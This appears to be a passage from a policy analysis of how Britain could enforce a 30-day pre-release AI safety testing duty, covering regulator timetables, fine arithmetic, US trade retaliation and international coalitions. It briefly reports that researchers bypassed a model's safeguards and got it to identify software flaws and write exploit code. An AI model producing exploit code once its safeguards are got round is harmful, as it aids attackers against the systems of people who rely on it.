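Suppose Parliament has passed the 30-day testing duty and given a regulator powers like Ofcom's. The hypothetical developer launches a new model in Britain and America on the same day without giving it to AISI. The timetable below draws on the 4chan case, in which Ofcom allowed ten working days for a reply to its provisional findings and issued its final decision 35 days after those findings.

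| Day | What the regulator does | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confirms with AISI that the developer never handed over the model | The developer calls it a minor update that needs no test |
| 2 | Demands training and release records from the parent and the London office | The developer challenges the demand in court |
| 12 | Receives the records | The computing figure is just below the limit, with no logs to support it |
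| 20 | Sends provisional findings | The developer offers access now if the regulator drops the case |
| 55 | Orders access within 14 days and imposes a fine | The developer appeals and asks the tribunal to suspend the order |
| 69 | Asks a court for orders against app stores, payment firms and cloud companies | The judge wants evidence of harm that only a test could supply |
| 83 | Waits for payment, since the developer has had the minimum 28 days | The developer says it will pay if it loses the appeal |
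| 90 | Asks a court to confirm the fine as a debt | Bailiffs are still weeks away |

Even if nothing stalls and the regulator wins every step, the model will have been on sale for three months, three times as long as the test would have taken. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the lawyer Graham Smith (2026) argues that giving a regulator wide powers leads to such delays because Parliament has to surround those powers with safeguards. Ofcom told the Lords that it must consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights and hear from companies before deciding. Removing those steps would make mistakes more likely.

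The condition drafted earlier would also let a developer avoid suspension by refusing the test, because the secretary of state can suspend supply only if AISI reports a serious risk, and AISI can't report on a model it has not received. AISI could examine the public version through an ordinary account, but the safeguards would hide some of what the model can do. It would be better to let the secretary of state suspend supply whenever a developer has not given AISI access, even without proof that the model is dangerous.

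The regulator could then demand access on day 2, give the developer three days to comply, and suspend the model on day 6, when few British businesses would depend on it. By day 90 many would, and suspending it would cut off ministers' own voters. The developer would respond to a day 6 suspension by asking the High Court that week to lift it. If the dispute were over whether the model counted as new, the judge would have to rule quickly on technical evidence, and the government might lose.

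A suspension would not be enough by itself. The developer saved an estimated £420 million by skipping the test and the wait. Even if the suspension covered everything it sells in Britain, the lost profit from day 6 to day 90 would come to:

85 × (£420m ÷ 365) ≈ £98m

The fine would have to take away the other £322 million. If the developer thought it had a 50% chance of never paying, the fine would need to be about £644 million, or 1.6% of its worldwide revenue. A cap of 10% of worldwide revenue, like the Online Safety Act's, would allow that, but a cap of 10% of British revenue would limit the fine to £140 million. In a similar dispute, Meta is arguing in court that Ofcom was wrong to base penalties on worldwide revenue (Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*).

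The hypothetical developer would probably give AISI the model before the ninety days were up, just as pornography sites added age checks as their fines arrived. It would likely do so between the provisional findings and the final decision, when the launch was over and it had little to lose by giving access. The fine should therefore depend on how long the model was on sale before AISI received it, so that handing it over late does not cancel the penalty.

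## Pressure from the developer's government and action with other countries

Even if a developer is willing to obey a British testing law, its own government can make obedience expensive or illegal, and can punish Britain for passing the law. The American government has recently used both kinds of pressure. In 2025 it responded to foreign digital rules by imposing tariffs and breaking off talks, and in June 2026 it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

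Britain has far more at stake in a dispute with Washington than in one with a single company. It sells about £60 billion of goods a year to the United States. If new tariffs cut those sales by 5%, exporters would lose £3 billion in sales, about seven times the hypothetical developer's yearly profit in Britain. The losses could fall on industries unrelated to AI, such as carmaking and whisky distilling.

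### How Washington has answered digital rules

In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs on countries whose taxes or regulations he thought unfair to American technology companies. That August he threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes or digital market rules, and to limit their purchases of American chips.

Canada gave way fastest. It had passed a 3% tax on large companies' revenue from digital services, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would drop the tax. The government put the repeal in a budget bill that November. The retreat is easy to understand, since the tax would have raised about C$7 billion over five years, while roughly three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States. But Canada gained only a return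 to the talks. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October Trump ended the talks again over a television advertisement by the government of Ontario.

Brazil resisted for longer. In July 2025 Washington opened a trade investigation that covered, among other things, Brazilian court orders to American social networks. It also raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50% and imposed financial sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had blocked X. Digital rules were only part of the dispute, since Trump also wanted Brazil to stop prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. The courts convicted Bolsonaro anyway. By the end of the year, the investigation was still open, but Washington had lifted the sanctions on Moraes and the extra tariffs on coffee, beef and some other foods. American shoppers had been paying for those tariffs.

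Britain has faced milder pressure. In September 2025 it signed the Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States, a memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The United States paused the deal in December, reportedly out of frustration with Britain's food standards, digital services tax and online safety rules. At the end of 2025 the deal was still on hold, and Britain still had both the tax and the Online Safety Act. The memorandum created no legal duties, so the United States was legally free to pause it.

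American officials also responded to the British order for access to Apple's encrypted cloud data, which had led Apple to withdraw its strongest encryption from British users. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, asked lawyers whether the order broke an agreement that lets British police request data directly from American companies. British investigators had good reason to want to keep that agreement. Britain reportedly then issued a narrower order that covered only British users' data.

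The European Union also came under pressure, despite its much larger market. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and X €120 million in December. The American trade representative then named nine European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, as possible targets for retaliation, and the State Department barred a former European commissioner from entering the country. Both fines still stood at the end of the year.

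The legal basis for some of these threats has since weakened. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's broadest tariffs did not authorise them. He can still use section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, but that requires an investigation first, so a country that passed an AI law would probably have some months' warning.

These disputes concerned taxes, competition, speech and privacy. No country has yet found out how the US government would respond to a compulsory safety test, and the cases are too different to show whether conceding works. Canada conceded and then faced higher tariffs. Brazil refused and got some relief, but it sends only about an eighth of its exports to the United States.

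### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, to defend their own systems. On 12 June the company received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as an order to end all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order was an export control. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not reliably check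 users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The cause was a security report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if the comparison is right, the order hindered defenders considerably and did little to stop attackers.

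On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to an approved group of American organisations. The group had more than a hundred members, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique. It also promised American officials earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for their research.

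British and EU diplomacy achieved little. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sought an exemption over the first weekend, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. British hospitals and financial firms that had built Fable into their work lost it without warning. The EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

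Lawyers doubt that the order was lawful. American export rules cover a foreigner's access to technology itself, such as source code. The Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The government's best reply is that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. The order also needed little preparation. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official told Congress that other departments had not reviewed it and did not have to.

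British users lost access to Fable because of a disagreement between Anthropic and the US government, which no foreign government had provoked. Britain had no AI law, and its officials at AISI had spent the weeks before the launch helping Anthropic test the model's safeguards.

The episode also shows how much more Washington can take from a developer than London can. Suppose the hypothetical developer's newest models bring in half of its £40 billion revenue, and an order like this one takes them offline for 19 days:

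50% × £40bn × (19 ÷ 365) ≈ £1.04bn

At a 30% margin that is £312 million of profit, about three-quarters of what the developer earns in Britain in a year. The true loss would be smaller, because many customers would use older models in the meantime. But Washington could do it again, and a developer selling shares to the public, as Anthropic is, also has to explain that risk to investors.

A request from the American government therefore has some of the force of an order. Bove cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the order. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request from Washington before a launch.

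### Whether restraint secures access

Some people conclude from these events that Britain should avoid provoking anyone. Britain depends on American models and cannot replace them soon, and the US government has shown that it will use tariffs and access to AI to pressure other countries. The New Statesman (2026) described a scenario called Europe 2031, in which countries' access to the best AI depends on how close they are to the United States. Britain joins the top group because it belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, while most EU countries are in the second group. Britain might lose its place in the top group if it passed a testing law that annoyed the US government.

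The opposite reading is that restraint does not secure access. Britain had already shown restraint in June, and the order treated its citizens the same as anyone else's. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI and gave it only to American organisations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models. The White House's request to hold back models from AISI became public later that month, two days after Andy Burnham met Trump in New York. Stan traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had approached OpenAI in June.

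The US reversal in October is the best evidence for restraint. AISI regained its access within weeks, without a British law to enforce it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presented the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. But the access could be interrupted again as easily as it was in September.

Each reading is right about a different kind of pressure. The June order was about security, and nothing in British regulation would have prevented it. Trade retaliation does depend on what a country does, so a government that declines to legislate for fear of Washington reduces its risk of tariffs, but it should not expect more secure access to models.

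Cutting off allies also harms the United States. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argued that the June order damaged the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad, because it gave other countries a reason to build or buy alternatives. This gives Britain some protection against a long cut-off but none against a short one.

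British founders concluded that Britain needs something to bargain with. Startup Coalition's *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs* praised AISI and the government's support for British AI companies but argued that the spending was far too small. Spending more may be good industrial policy, but it would take years to produce a company or a component that Washington would hesitate to lose.

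### A duty that Washington could accept

A British law is less likely to bring retaliation if it requires something the American government already wants. In an executive order of 2 June, Trump asked developers to give American officials their most powerful models 30 days before release, although compliance is formally voluntary. On 9 October his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. American trade officials would find it hard to call a 30-day British test discriminatory, especially if it also applied to Google DeepMind in London and to Chinese companies selling in Britain.

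The September request was about who tests first. If the American review took 30 days and AISI could start its own 30-day test only afterwards, a developer would wait 60 days to launch instead of 30. The case that developers could bear a British test depended on AISI working while they did their own checks, and testing in sequence would remove much of that overlap. Ministers would do better to persuade the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to let AISI work alongside it than to insist on going first.

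A worse problem with the British condition drafted earlier is that an order like the one in June would make it illegal for a developer to give AISI's staff the model, because they are foreign nationals. The condition would then bar the developer from releasing the model in any country, including the United States. An American company in that position would certainly break the British law, and few people would blame it.

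Parliament could address this with a narrow exception. If a foreign government legally forbade a developer to give AISI a model, the developer could launch it elsewhere, but not in Britain until AISI had had its 30 days. A mere request, like the one in September, would not count. A company would gain little by encouraging its government to make a request, and it would lose British sales for as long as it relied on a formal order. Lawyers would argue about borderline cases, such as a request with an obvious threat behind it.

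### What governments have signed

Ministers say they want to agree common safeguards through Britain's presidency of the G20 before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists the main elements of the planned agreement, the Manchester Compact, as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Burnham had already offered Britain as an honest broker in September, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

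Unlike a coalition of smaller countries, the G20 would bring in both governments whose companies lead the field. But it works by consensus, and its declarations have no legal force. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the other members issued a declaration without it. A compact made that way would leave out the government that has most control over OpenAI and Anthropic. Waiting for the G20 would also delay legislation. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) gives the dates as 27 and 28 November 2027, so if ministers waited for the summit before introducing a bill, its duties could hardly take effect before late 2028.

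A smaller group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) counted six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. These commitments are not binding in the sense used here, since a company can decide for itself that a test is not appropriate. The signatures do show that some American developers will accept international commitments that their government has not joined.

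The most formal of the new arrangements, and the narrowest, is the competition cooperation agreement that Britain and the EU signed in February 2026. It lets the CMA, the European Commission and the competition authorities of EU countries tell each other about important cases and coordinate their investigations. Authorities still generally need a company's consent before they pass on its confidential information, and each one reaches its own decision. The agreement might have reduced the confusion in the Microsoft case, when the Commission accepted licensing promises that the CMA had refused. If two frontier developers tried to merge, it would help the authorities agree on one remedy, which the companies would find much harder to resist than two conflicting ones. It does not give either side the power to impose safety conditions.

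### Trading only with certified countries

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed a stronger form of cooperation in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international body would set minimum safety standards for AI and certify countries whose laws and enforcement met them. Each government would inspect its own companies. Members would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries or made with it, and could refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that AI needs.

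Aviation already works partly this way. The United States checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. In May 2021 it found that Mexico did not. Until September 2023, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones. The restriction applied to every Mexican airline, however safe, so the whole industry had a reason to press its government for better supervision.

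Applied to AI, the scheme would have American inspectors check laboratories in San Francisco, which British inspectors cannot enter. A company could not escape by moving to a country with weaker rules, because it would lose the markets for its products. But the plan depends on the largest economies taking part. If the United States stayed out, Britain, as a member, would have to ban American models and everything foreign companies had made with them, which would now include a large part of ordinary trade. The threat of a ban would be credible against a small country trying to attract careless developers, but not against the United States.

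A reduced version would suit Britain better. Besides letting AISI reuse some foreign results, Parliament could let ministers waive the British test altogether for models from countries whose own tests are equally good. That would give Washington a reason to share its methods with AISI, and it would not require Britain to ban anything.

### Middle powers together

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has made the best-known case for cooperation among smaller powers. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, he said that like-minded democracies were working together on AI so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers [giant cloud companies]". At the G7 summit in June, he compared the loss of Fable to the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions depended on the same few firms.

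Proposals differ widely in how much they ask. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, called for shared standards on who may examine a frontier model, when, and with what kind of access. At present each developer agrees these terms with each government separately, which leaves it vulnerable to pressure from any one of them. RUSI contrasted the EU's power to evaluate models, which rests on a published law, with the American preview, which depends on a classified threshold.

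In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues went much further, proposing that middle powers agree not to build AI that far exceeds human ability, monitor one another, and put growing trade pressure on countries outside the agreement, including the United States and China. The proposal reflects more concern about the danger described in AISI's letter than most governments have shown. But countries that adopted it would risk a trade war with their largest customers, and Canada gave up a tax within two days to avoid one.

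Critics doubt that even modest coalitions would hold. Chatham House supports middle-power cooperation but calls minimum global governance a "non-starter" without the United States and its companies. It also expects American allies to compete for access to the best models, and suggests that a "trusted partners" scheme, which the G7 discussed in June, would widen the gap between countries with and without access. Britain is the country most likely to leave a coalition early, since it would probably be offered one of the best places in the scheme. If Britain left, France and Germany would have good reason not to rely on it again.

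### What more markets add

The leverage calculation shows what a coalition would gain if it stayed together. The hypothetical developer makes 3.5% of its revenue in Britain. Suppose it also makes 2.5% each in Canada and South Korea, 2% in Australia, 1.5% in Brazil and 15% in the EU, and that all six require the same test. As before, the test costs £20 million, a 30-day worldwide delay costs £400 million, and a longer delay costs proportionately more.

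| Who requires the test | Share of revenue | Yearly profit lost by refusing | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK alone | 3.5% | £420m | 30 days |
| UK, Canada and Australia | 8% | £960m | 70 days |
| The same, with South Korea and Brazil | 12% | £1,440m | 106 days |
| The same, with the EU | 27% | £3,240m | 241 days |

Without the EU, the five countries could together impose a delay more than three times as long as Britain could alone. Most of the gain arises because a worldwide delay costs the developer the same whether one country or five require it. Each country that joins increases what the developer would lose by refusing but adds almost nothing to the cost of complying.

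That holds only if the countries share one test. If each of the five ran its own test at the same time, the developer would pay for five and wait once:

£400m + (5 × £20m) = £500m

It would still accept. If the tests ran one after another, it would pay and wait five times:

5 × £420m = £2,100m

The developer would then refuse, because leaving all five markets would cost it only £1,440 million. Five governments that each wrote a reasonable 30-day rule without consulting one another could drive out a developer that would have accepted any one of the rules on its own.

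A coalition can use its extra bargaining power to demand a longer wait or to make a short one more likely to survive if members leave. Suppose the five countries demanded a 100-day wait, which would cost the developer about £1,350 million, and Washington then persuaded Canada to drop out. Refusing would now cost the developer only £1,140 million, so it would leave the other four countries. A 30-day wait would cost it £420 million, and refusing would still cost £660 million even if Canada, South Korea and Brazil all dropped out. Since Washington can threaten members one at a time, the shorter wait looks wiser.

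The calculation leaves out what members would owe one another. If the United States put tariffs on Australia because of a joint rule, the others would have to decide whether to share the cost or respond with tariffs of their own. The EU has had a law for responding to economic coercion since 2023, but had never used it by the end of 2025, and the law protects only EU members. Without a commitment to support one another, coalition members would combine their markets but each face US pressure alone.

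Agreeing on one test would also take time and require countries to give up some control. South Korea's computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so the countries would first have to settle which models the test covered. The EU took more than three years to turn a proposal into a law in force. Each additional agency that received an unreleased model would be another place it could be stolen from, so developers would want only one body to hold it. The White House gave security as its reason for the September request.

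Britain has the strongest claim to provide that body. AISI already works in a network of government testers that includes Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States, and few of its partners have comparable staff. Britain would do the testing, and the countries that accepted its results would contribute their markets. Those countries would want a say in what AISI tested and would want to see its findings, which would be difficult because AISI's access depends partly on developers trusting it with secrets.

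Britain could legislate before all this is in place. An Act could start with the British test alone, let ministers recognise equivalent tests elsewhere, and allow other countries to rely on AISI's results as their own laws came into force. The wait should be short at first, when the developer's decision whether to accept it would be closest because only access to the British market would depend on it.
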